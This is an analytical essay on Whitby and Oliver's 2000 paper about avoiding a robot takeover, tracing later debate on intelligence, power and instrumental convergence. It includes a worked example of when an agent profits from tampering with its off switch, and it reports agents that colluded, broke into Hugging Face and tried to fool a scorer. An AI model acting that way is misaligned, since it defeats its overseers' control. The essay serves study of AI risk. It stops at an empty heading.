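# Whitby and Oliver's "How to Avoid a Robot Takeover" (2000)

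## The paper and the predictions it answered

*How to Avoid a Robot Takeover* is a short philosophical paper from March 2000 about whether intelligent machines could come to rule humans and how people might prevent this. In the late 1990s, several scientists had told a wide public that machines would soon surpass their makers and might then dominate them. Whitby and Oliver (2000) replied that such a takeover is possible, but neither inevitable nor probable. Their reason, reflected in the subtitle *Political and Ethical Choices in the Design and Introduction of Intelligent Artifacts*, was that the outcome depends on decisions people make when they design machines and bring them into use.

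Blay Whitby is a philosopher at the University of Sussex in England. By 2000 he had published two books on the ethics of AI, both listed on the University of Sussex's page *Blay Whitby*: a "handbook of professionalism" in 1988 and *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* in 1996. He has long wanted people in computing to take what his Sussex research profile calls a "more professional and responsible attitude" to their work. He was still active in July 2026, when he served on the programme committee of an AISB symposium on AI, consciousness and ethics at Sussex. The title page gives no post or institution for Kane Oliver, and the paper's bibliography, which includes two of Whitby's books, lists nothing by Oliver.

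The title page is dated 17 March 2000, and Whitby converted the text into web pages on 28 March from a file named "BlayAISB00.tex". The file name points to the 2000 convention of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British body. A call for abstracts gives the convention's dates as 17 to 20 April, in Birmingham. It is unclear which of the convention's symposia the paper belonged to, if any. A plausible one is the symposium on AI, ethics and "(quasi-)human rights", where the computer scientist Joanna Bryson presented *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)* (2000), but neither paper mentions the other. But in a note, Whitby and Oliver answer an objection from when the paper "was originally presented", so they had already given it somewhere by 28 March, almost three weeks before the convention opened.

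### Warwick, de Garis and Moravec

Whitby and Oliver's main opponent was Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics (the study of communication and control in humans and machines) at the University of Reading. They thought his account of a robot takeover was "in many ways the fullest and most coherent". At a British Association meeting in September 1995, he forecast that within fifty years someone would build a computer to match some human thinking abilities, and that its successors would copy themselves and eventually surpass humans. Connor (1995) reported the forecast for the *Independent* in *Machines 'could take over planet'*. Warwick argued that because humans are not "nice and generous" to less intelligent animals, nobody should count on intelligent robots to treat people any better.

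He set out more of his reasoning in an article for the university press, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He argued that humans owe their position above other animals to intelligence, not speed or strength. He predicted that machines would become more intelligent than humans, partly because a network can spread its decisions over a wide area. Once people depend on a network, he argued, they can no longer safely switch it off. His examples were an automatic missile defence in wartime and the Internet. He wrote that when machines reach human intelligence, people must be "ready to face a life of slavery". Whitby and Oliver direct much of their criticism at the assumption that greater intelligence leads to power.

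Whitby and Oliver cite Warwick's *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998), which Andrew (1999), reviewing it for *Kybernetes*, describes as a light revision of Warwick's *March of the Machines* from the year before. Its second chapter describes the year 2050, and Fehlinger (1999) copied out long passages of it for an internet mailing list. In these passages, machines keep humans as labourers for rough ground and awkward corners. "Humans are kept for their usefulness," Warwick writes, "and those who are not useful are removed." The machines castrate them and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. A labourer starts at 12, works almost 16 hours a day, and is usually worn out and ready for the incinerator by 27 or 28. A few wild humans hide underground from the gassings.

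Kevin Warwick proposed two remedies for the machine takeover he predicted. The publisher's description of *In the Mind of the Machine* credits him with an urgent call for an "anti-proliferation treaty", a phrase that recalls nuclear arms control. His other remedy was to link humans with machines, and he experimented on himself. In August 1998 he began a nine-day trial with a capsule of electronics under the skin of his arm, so that doors opened and lights came on as he approached. He told Salon, for its October 1999 profile *Professor cyborg*, that people had to connect machine intelligence to the human brain, and that it was "a race against time".

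Warwick's confidence in his forecast is hard to determine. In 1995 he claimed only that machines might displace humans, and that it "would be crazy to say it can't happen". In a 1997 article he said the human reign would end "before long". Two years later he told Salon that intelligent machines would "more than likely" surpass people at some point, and Andrew read the 2050 chapter as a worst case. Whitby and Oliver complain that the writers they oppose confuse what is possible with what is inevitable. The complaint seems fair for the 1997 article, at least. But Warwick also called for a treaty and wired up his own arm to "maybe save the world", so he probably did not think the outcome was settled.

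The AI researcher Hugo de Garis put a draft of his book *The Artilect War* on the web in 1999 ("artilect" is short for artificial intellect). According to Whitby and Oliver, he started from Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, and used it to justify the claim that computer power would double every year. Later in the draft he stated flatly that "progress will be exponential". Annual doubling multiplies power about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty, so a forecaster who assumes it can concede that present machines are weak and still expect far more powerful ones within a generation. De Garis called the result "species dominance". Whitby and Oliver say he "seems" to mean rule without consent, much as in Warwick's prediction. Unlike Warwick, de Garis gave a part to humans who side with the machines.

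The roboticist Hans Moravec made similar technical forecasts and, like Warwick, expected humans to lose first place, but he was much more cheerful about it. Whitby and Oliver cite his *Mind Children* (1988) in a single sentence of their introduction. In his essay *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected mass-produced, general-purpose robots to become possible in about a decade. They would begin as "literal-minded slaves", and their arrival would greatly speed up the evolution of robots towards full intelligence. New York Press (1999) reported that he advised humans in a later book to "gracefully retire". Casti (1999) reviewed books by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil for *Nature*, recommended both, and called them a blueprint for shoving *Homo sapiens* "off centre-stage".

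### Three kinds of domination

Whitby and Oliver use "robot" for "any type of intelligent artifact or non-natural autonomous agent", which can include software without a body. This is broader than the everyday meaning but close to Warwick's. Andrew notes that Warwick uses "machine" and "robot" interchangeably, and that the greatest threat in Warwick's book may come from networks like those that deal on the stock market, because no human checks what they do, for the sake of speed. Whitby and Oliver themselves imagine a takeover by a central intelligence, perhaps resident on the Internet, with an army of less intelligent robots "to do the dirty work".

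Whitby and Oliver distinguish three scenarios of "domination". In the first, which this report calls tyrannical domination, machines directly exert power over people who have not agreed to it. Warwick's labour camps are the obvious example.

They call the second "cultural reliance", in which people drift into dependence because they care more about comfort than about controlling their technology. Whitby had described this in his 1988 book with the image of a "warm electric blanket". Eventually, without any conquest, humans "more or less willingly surrender power" to some autonomous machine.

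The third scenario, co-evolution, is the least clear. Humans and machines both change, the humans growing more dependent or the machines more useful, until one might reasonably talk of domination by the machines. In extreme cases, the people at the end of the process could differ so much from people now that Whitby and Oliver consider prediction worthless. They think the milder cases reduce to one of the other two scenarios. They return to co-evolution briefly in a closing chess metaphor, imagining a game in which "Yoko decides that white was the best choice after all". This looks like a reference to the artist Yoko Ono, who made a chess set with only white pieces. With both sides the same colour, it is unclear who is playing whom or what would count as mate. Warwick's implants arguably belong here too. He told Salon that a person with a brain linked to a computer is "something different"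 and that "your values and judgment will change", so his defence against the first scenario would take people some way into the third.

"How to Avoid a Robot Takeover" distinguishes a takeover from an "over-take", in which machines surpass humans in some or all abilities. Whitby and Oliver do not dispute that an over-take could happen, but they deny that it must lead to a takeover. They suggest, as a counterexample, that an advanced culture of artifacts might be superior to humans but uninterested in ruling them, and simply withdraw from contact. They put any remaining objection to being overtaken down to "egotistical worries about our own superiority". The counterexample succeeds logically, because one possible case is enough to show that a takeover need not follow. But it doesn't show how likely machines would be to withdraw, and machines with no wish to rule could still do a great deal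 of harm. Whitby and Oliver also dismiss the remaining objection a bit quickly, since people might mind losing first place for reasons other than vanity.

### Why only the first scenario gets a full treatment

Nearly everything after the introduction concerns the first scenario, tyranny. Whitby and Oliver say this is mainly for lack of space, and tyranny is also what the writers they oppose had predicted. They claim that showing humans can avoid a takeover in this scenario will "very strongly suggest" that humans can avoid one in the other two, because all three would require people to make and enforce a relatively large number of clearly mistaken choices.

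I̶t is hard to see why the result should carry over.

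## Is a takeover possible, and would superior intelligence bring it about?

In *The possibility of robot domination*, the first chapter after their introduction, Whitby and Oliver ask only whether the tyranny that Warwick and de Garis describe is logically possible, "however unlikely" it may be. They conclude that it is, because nobody can show that technical progress will not accelerate, and someone might make an enormous breakthrough tomorrow. This establishes little, since many outlandish things are logically possible, but it does rule out the easiest reply to Warwick, that the whole idea is absurd.

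### Perri 6 and the "machine persons"

The best case that a takeover is absurd came from Perri 6, a British social scientist whose surname is the numeral, in his 1999 report *Morals for Robots and Cyborgs*. He thought a takeover was a myth, though he took AI seriously. In *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001), he wrote that machines could now make socially significant decisions autonomously, and that people had to work out which decisions to delegate to them. Whitby and Oliver report that his argument against a takeover starts with what robots would need to seize power. They would need a vast stock of knowledge about the real world, which would take a lot of time and energy to acquire. They would also need judgement, which for Perri 6 involves analogy and "lateral" thinking as well as analysis. Finally, they would have to act together, and he thought purely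 rational agents find that harder than agents with shared cultural values.

Perri 6 concluded that robots could acquire judgement and the capacity for collective action only by becoming "machine persons", full participants in human society. If they then gained power, it would hardly be a takeover, because they would gain it from inside that society, by means and for reasons that humans usually accept as legitimate. He called this the "central incoherence" of the takeover myth.

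That last step looks weak. Belonging to human society has never stopped people from taking power illegitimately. Generals who stage coups share a culture with the people they overthrow, and they depend on it because their soldiers have to recognise their orders as orders. Whitby and Oliver do not make this objection, but they dispute the earlier steps. They agree that the knowledge would be very expensive, but not that it would therefore be impossible to acquire. They are also not convinced that a robot with only reason to go on would be incapable of judgement and collective action. They say little about judgement, but on collective action they point to experiments with the prisoner's dilemma.

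### Cooperation between rational machines

The game takes its name from a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), about two robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does. So two rational robbers both confess, and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

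Repetition can change this. Suppose a player scores 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. After each round, another follows with probability *p*. Each player's rule is to cooperate until the other defects, and then to defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is at least one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash noted in the early 1950s that two players could sustain this rule in a game with no fixed end.

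Whitby and Oliver cite the philosopher Peter Danielson, who in *Artificial Morality* (1992) built "moral robots" that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of such games. Whitby and Oliver see in this kind of research "a strong possibility (if nothing more)" that some moral behaviour is entirely rational and therefore programmable.

The hedge is right, because a tournament of small games is very different from a campaign against humanity. But the tournament still puts Perri 6's claim in doubt, since his claim depends on merely rational agents being unable to cooperate. Software also has an option that people lack. Programs can read each other's code, so a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. Two such copies will cooperate even in a single round, and neither side could do better by submitting a different program. Machines have also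 acted collectively in practice, when hundreds of AI agents took part in a joint break-in in July 2026. Whitby and Oliver don't discuss the implication that if rational machines can cooperate with each other, they might cooperate with people for the same reasons.

### Intelligence and power

Whitby and Oliver defend the possibility of a takeover against Perri 6, but they also criticise Warwick. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, they object that he repeatedly assumes that intelligence is sufficient for power, which they call "clearly false". They argue that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies and never have, and that other factors matter at least as much as intelligence, and probably more. They attribute the mistake to "understandable hubris in academics and intellectuals". They do not name the other factors because they consider the movement of power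 between groups too complex for a short paper.

Whitby had already argued in 1996 that there was no consistent historical trend of the most intelligent people acquiring the most authority, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015).

In a note, Whitby and Oliver add that there is no scientific reason to treat intelligence as a single scale for comparing humans and machines directly. This makes "more intelligent than humans" hard to define, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous machine. A machine far better than people at planning and persuasion could be dangerous even if it were very bad at manual tasks, whether or not anyone could rank its overall intelligence. Warwick also accepted that intelligence is not a single scale. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a review of his next book, quotes him describing it as "a complex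 multi-dimensional facility".

Whitby and Oliver now return to Perri 6 and agree with him that power requires far more than intelligence. This fits a little awkwardly with their previous argument. They have just said that rational machines might manage judgement and cooperation, so they can't rely heavily on either as an obstacle. The remaining obstacles are the resources needed to acquire knowledge and the question of why a machine would try to take over.

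### Were they fair to Warwick?

Whitby and Oliver are too harsh when they say that Warwick cites "no factor other than intelligence" in support of his prediction. In *Kevin Warwick*, an undated interview, Christopher asked him for his evidence. Warwick said that humans dominate because of their intelligence, "coupled with the power to do something about it", and that something both more intelligent and more powerful would "most likely" end up in control. This adds a second factor, but it makes the argument almost trivial, because anything more powerful than humans would have more power than they do.

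A better defence is in Warwick's 1997 article, where he considers a superhuman baby with a thousand times the normal brain power. He writes that people could probably give it the "concrete wellington treatment" and slip it into the Thames at night. So he did not think intelligence alone was enough for a takeover, at least in a single body that people could get hold of. He thought machine networks were different because they spread, people come to depend on them, and someone might arm them. Without any physical means, he wrote, such networks could only take over banking, the stock exchange and trade, though that is already a lot.

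Warwick's argument in the book that Whitby and Oliver cite also relies on more than intelligence. In his review of the book, Andrew reports that the threat comes from machines that acquire a goal of self-preservation. He also found that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, a criterion with "a flavour of tautology". On that definition, Whitby and Oliver's counterexample fails, because whoever rules counts as the more intelligent. But a faster computer or a better chess program would then no longer show that machines were becoming more intelligent in the sense Warwick needs. Whitby and Oliver are right to reject the step from intelligence to power, but they are wrong to claim that Warwick offers no other argument.

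### A larger gap, and minds that can be copied

Whitby and Oliver's evidence compares humans with other humans, whereas Warwick was comparing humans with other animals. Height may be a poor guide to who is the best player in a professional basketball team, because everyone there is tall, but it would still decide a match against six-year-olds. Similarly, intelligence could matter little among politicians but a great deal between politicians and something far more intelligent. No government has ever faced such a thing, so the history of human government can't settle the question.

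A machine might not need to be much more intelligent than people to take over. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI of roughly human intelligence could gain economic and political influence by having itself copied. Copies of a similar design might also coordinate better than people do. Other things being equal, a mind that thought twice as fast as a person would win at any intellectual task with a time limit, including tasks that need social skill.

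The number of copies that could run at once is very uncertain. Sotala and Yampolskiy give two estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, 10¹⁴ operations per second from Moravec and 10¹⁷ from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached about 10¹⁶, in a slightly different unit. Ignoring the difference in units, that is enough for a hundred minds by Moravec's estimate and a tenth of one by Bostrom's.

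Whitby and Oliver reply to Warwick that power depends on factors other than intelligence. They show that intelligence is not sufficient for power. The most serious problem with their reply seems to be that it doesn't show intelligent machines would lack the other factors. Numbers and organisation are surely among these, and copying the machines could supply both.

Andrew offers Whitby and Oliver some support. He argues that the right comparison is between a breakaway faction of machines and humans together with their loyal machines, and on that comparison a takeover looks rather less likely. But this depends on the loyal machines staying loyal, which would be hard to count on if they were copies of the ones that broke away.

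Sotala and Yampolskiy are less fair when they file *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover* under "Little risk, no action needed", since Whitby and Oliver warn against complacency and list precautions.

### Two answers from 2025

The dispute over intelligence and power has continued. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They do not claim to know how it would do so. Someone who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, and they think conflict with a superhuman AI would be similar.

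Whitby and Oliver had criticized the chess comparison 25 years earlier. In *A metaphor*, they point out that chess has a closed world and fixed rules, and think a takeover becomes less likely the less the real world resembles chess. Yudkowsky and Soares argue the opposite, that the cleverer side can make moves the other never imagined when nobody knows all the rules. They compare humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing Spanish guns. But smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spanish, so better technology did not win that war alone. Cortés had to recruit those allies, though, and a machine might recruit people too.

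Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are much closer to Whitby and Oliver. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They too separate intelligence from power. They point out that people today differ little biologically from people of the distant past, but technology has given them vastly more control over their surroundings. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, they forecast that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. They also expect AI to affect society slowly, because inventing a method, building applications and getting people to adopt them all take time.

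The main question is whether an AI system could turn ability into power without people handing the power over. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly point out that ability does not automatically become power, and that organisations decide what to connect a system to. Their argument is weaker where organisations have reasons to connect a system to everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that firms have a strong economic incentive to automate, and that a decision-maker can come to rely on a machine that officially only carries out orders. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is also partly a prescription, and the claim that people should keep control is not evidence that they will.

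Slow change so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the automated part of AI research takes no time and humans are the bottleneck. Reducing the human share of the work from all of it to half only doubles the speed, but reducing it from half to one hundredth makes research another fifty times faster. (Sotala and Yampolskiy make this argument but give the figure as ninety-nine.) Progress could therefore look manageable until quite late.

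### From "not inevitable" to "not probable"

Whitby and Oliver argue that a takeover is not inevitable, but they mostly assert, rather than argue, that it is not probable. In the chapter on inevitability, they decline to consider "the level of technical probability involved", saying only that technology has always been extremely difficult to predict. In the next chapter, they call it "our contention" that a takeover is not probable.

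This does not follow from anything Whitby and Oliver have shown. Something is not inevitable if its probability is anything below 100%. Ten coin tosses will not inevitably produce a head, but the chance of at least one is 1,023 in 1,024. They accuse Warwick and the others of confusing the possible with the inevitable, then make a similar mistake in the other direction.

Whitby and Oliver's argument could still work if they filled in the missing steps. The probability of a takeover in their first scenario is the probability that machines would be capable of it, times the probability that capable machines would be motivated to attempt it, times the probability that people's efforts to stop such machines would fail. Whitby and Oliver set the first probability aside. They argue that the motivation is not certain, so the second could be anything below 100%. Their argument therefore depends mainly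 on the third being low, and for that they rely on a belief that people will make the right choices.

A takeover could also be "not probable" and still be likely enough to deserve attention. If someone put the probability of capable machines at 90%, of a motive at 50% and of failed safeguards at one in three, the probability of a takeover would be 15%. That is improbable, but most people would still want to know more about the risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy make the comparison with asteroids. Even a high estimate puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact at about 0.1% per century, and scientists still consider the matter worth studying.

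### What has changed since 2000

Whitby and Oliver set technical probability aside in the main text but discuss it in their first note. They write that the state of the art is "clearly very distant" from what Warwick, de Garis and Moravec envisaged. They add that AI has a history of impressive techniques that turned out not to generalise, which suggests that more obstacles lie ahead. This was reasonable in 2000, but it is the part of their case that has aged worst. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same general-purpose models that write software also work on mathematics, so the objection that AI techniques do not generalise is now much weaker.

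Perri 6, like Whitby and Oliver, imagined robots spending their own time and energy to acquire real-world knowledge. Instead, companies paid to train models on enormous quantities of text that people had already written, in order to sell a product. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy what the model has learned very cheaply. Acquiring knowledge is still expensive, but the expense no longer gives a machine much reason to avoid acquiring it.

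Some knowledge remains hard to get because nobody has written it down, such as who in a ministry actually makes the decisions. A machine trying to gain power would probably need much of it. But more than a billion people now use AI, and many tell it about their work, so even this knowledge may be becoming easier to get.

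## Would machines have a motive to take over?

Whitby and Oliver think that almost everyone who predicts a takeover leaves out the most important thing, which is why machines would want one. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, they complain that these writers assume machines able to dominate humanity would want to. They suspect the writers of unconsciously projecting human motives onto machines. Many people want power over others, so it is easy to imagine that anything clever enough would want it too.

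Whitby and Oliver find only two hints of a motive in the predictions. Warwick suggests that the machines would know best, and de Garis describes humans who side with the machines for reasons of their own. Neither gives the machines a reason to act. A dentist may know best how people should look after their teeth without wanting to rule them. Andrew noticed another motive in Warwick's book, the goal of self-preservation. Whitby and Oliver do not discuss it, which is a pity, because later writers put it at the centre of their case.

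Domination would also take a great deal of effort, and Whitby and Oliver wonder why robots would bother. This is a good question, but in asking it they may be projecting human traits onto machines too. People avoid effort partly because it is tiring and dull, and a machine need not mind either. A machine would still have a reason to avoid effort that took time or computing power away from its goal.

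Whitby and Oliver then go further than their argument allows. They write that nobody in 2000 is in a position even to begin discussing the goals of intelligent artifacts, but in the next sentence they assert that there is "no reason at all" to suppose that future robots would automatically acquire a motive to dominate. If it is too early to discuss machines' goals, it is also too early to be sure that domination won't be among them. Their weaker claim, that such a motive is not inevitable, is much easier to defend.

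Whitby and Oliver concede that malevolent humans might deliberately program machines to dominate people, but they set this aside as a familiar problem, "highly distinct" from a robot takeover. Yet if someone built such a machine and it succeeded, the result would be tyranny in their sense of the word. The source of the motive hardly matters to anyone estimating the probability of a takeover.

### Motives without a wish to rule

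The main objection to their argument came some years later, when the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*.

Bostrom at first agrees with Whitby and Oliver, warning against assuming that machines have human drives. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, and the artist had apparently assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive.

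Bostrom's first thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and by a final goal he means something an agent wants for its own sake. A very intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

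Bostrom argues that planning well may not require moral understanding, in reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

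The orthogonality thesis supports Whitby and Oliver's case against Warwick, because it implies that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want to rule. It also implies that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine care about people. The thesis only concerns which goals are possible, so it can't show which are likely.

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, threatens Whitby and Oliver's argument. An agent that can't achieve its goal immediately can do more to achieve it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It will play none once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro writes that members of his audiences have stood up and screamed at him about this argument, although his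 nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with it.

By the same reasoning, an agent has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because it will probably do less for its present goal if it lets people change it. Extra resources are also useful for most goals. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for these tendencies because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want.

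Robots might resist human control because humans could stop them from doing something else, even something quite harmless.

### When resisting shutdown pays

An invented example illustrates how strong this motive would be. An agent cares only about finishing one task, so it values success at 1 and failure at 0. If people leave it running, it succeeds with probability 0.9, but there is a 20% chance that someone shuts it down first, in which case it fails. Its expected value is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Ruling out a shutdown would raise this to 0.9, a gain of 0.18. The agent would therefore benefit from preventing shutdown only if doing so lowered its expected value by less than 0.18 in other ways.

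Tampering with the off switch could take time or risk discovery. Suppose the agent escapes detection with probability *q*, and people always shut it down if they catch it. Tampering then gives it 0.9*q*, which is more than the 0.72 it gets by leaving the switch alone only if *q* is above 0.8, meaning that people would catch fewer than one attempt in five. An agent that people rarely shut down has even less reason to tamper. If its chance of being shut down were 1%, tampering would help only if it escaped detection more than 99 times in 100.

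The motive also depends on what the agent values. If its designers made it value an orderly shutdown at 0.9, the same as it expects from carrying on, it would expect 0.9 either way and gain nothing by resisting. (Whether anyone can reliably train an agent to have exactly that preference is another matter.)

The example also assumes that whatever raises the probability of success promotes the goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires some account of what it means to promote a goal, so this assumption can be disputed.

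Even when a machine has reason to resist being switched off, staying on requires far less than ruling humanity. An agent that has to book a train ticket, for example, needs to stay on for only a few minutes. Domination would probably be worthwhile only for an agent that had a very large or open-ended goal, expected people to keep interfering, and thought it could defeat them. But such an agent would not need to be hostile. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a powerful machine could threaten human existence merely by being indifferent to whether people survive.

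### Gallow's reply

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most people don't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Whitby and Oliver raise a similar question about effort. Gallow also warns against assuming that a superintelligent machine would find the drawbacks of such a pursuit minor. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so that assumption is already a guess about the machine's desires.

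Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically. Bostrom's argument is supposed to work even if we know nothing about a machine's goals, so Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In any single choice between two acts, the draw is as likely to produce desires that favour one as the other, so Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if the acts are disabling an off switch and leaving it alone.

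The result changes when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If how much Sia likes each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be its favourite. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so it keeps them with probability two thirds.

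For the same reason, Sia tends to prefer acts that leave it more choices later. Gallow shows that this preference can work against self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives. Other things being equal, Sia will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin that way. Gallow also finds a tendency towards acts that leave less to chance, but no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

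Even the tendency to preserve goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

Gallow's argument works well against the claim that almost any intelligent machine would seek power, whatever it wanted, but less well against a more modest claim about the machines people actually build. Companies train AI systems to finish tasks rather than giving them random goals, and a system can't finish a task after someone has shut it down. Gallow recognizes that training for a task makes a desire to perform it more likely, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument. A machine that wants roughly what its makers intended is less alarming than one with random desires, like Sia, but it is also more likely to have a reason to stay on.

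### "Little risk, no action needed"

In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy used instrumental convergence to answer Whitby and Oliver, whom they cite for the claim that AGIs will not have "any particular motivation to act against us". They find this claim intuitively appealing but think there are strong theoretical arguments against it. Following Omohundro and Bostrom, they expect many types of AI system to tend to copy themselves, acquire resources and break into other machines, without regard for anyone's safety. They think the right design might partly prevent this, but that designers may not foresee how a system's parts will interact, so a machine could end up with goals very different from the intended ones.

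This is a good reply to the "no reason at all" passage. But they put the paper under the heading "Little risk, no action needed", which is for authors who see no risk in autonomous AGI or find the possible consequences acceptable. Whitby and Oliver do neither, and they hardly recommend doing nothing. They warn against complacency, compare the task to crime prevention, and ask how people can avoid "generating the motive, means and opportunity". That question implies that people might otherwise generate a motive, which fits badly with what Whitby and Oliver wrote a chapter earlier.

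Both sides think that design matters, but they disagree about what happens if nobody takes special care. Whitby and Oliver think that machines would have no motive to dominate unless people made mistakes. Omohundro thinks that machines would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers specifically counteracted these tendencies.

### Goals that nobody wrote in

Gallow ends by calling for careful empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, and by 2026 researchers had begun to do some. Whitby and Oliver wrote about programmers giving a robot a motive, or the robot acquiring one automatically. Modern AI systems mostly get their goals, if that is the right word, from training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want the model to learn the task, but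 it could learn to get high scores from the grader instead. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

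A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Putting the grader's preferences in documents mattered because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may act as though it is being tested.

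The growing gap could have meant only that the later model was better at acting on whatever it had read. Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences about coding style, such as which kind of loop to use, and these tests included pairs of authorities without the grader. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, but its behaviour changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

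This is fairly strong evidence that a machine can have goals nobody deliberately gave it, but much weaker evidence of a motive to take over. A model that seeks a high score will do what the grader rewards, and in the 9% case that meant keeping its promises. Højmark and colleagues worry about what such a model would do with a flawed grader or none at all, and suggest that in the extreme it might try to seize control of the grading. Their test can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The second would be much closer to what Bostrom describes.

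### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents jointly broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. The most detailed outside account of their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that some of the tests were impossible to pass in the permitted way, so agents looked for a general method of fooling the scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

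Breaking into other machines was one of the behaviours Sotala and Yampolskiy had expected from systems with ordinary goals. The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Bostrom's separation of intelligence from goals would allow an agent to understand that something is wrong and still do it.

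Self-preservation fits the episode less well. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, or even end their runs, to get information for the others. One still had a very large budget left and hesitated, but then reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero. This is what one would expect from the arithmetic in the shutdown example, since an agent with almost no chance of success loses almost nothing by stopping. Bostrom had also allowed for something like this, arguing that software agents able to copy themselves might care little about the survival of any one copy, as long as their goals survived.

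One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". This seems right about the means the agents were willing to use. But the incident is weak evidence that they wanted to rule humans, because their apparent motive was to pass a test. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, or how training produced their behaviour, so it would be rash to conclude that there was a limit to the harm they would do.

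The incident is hardest to reconcile with Whitby and Oliver's argument from effort. They doubted that robots would go to great trouble without a strong reason to want power, but these agents worked for days, and in large numbers, for a pass mark. They didn't need to, because they had found a way to produce answers that the scorer would have accepted. They held back only because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got the answers.

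## The measures they propose and how they hold up

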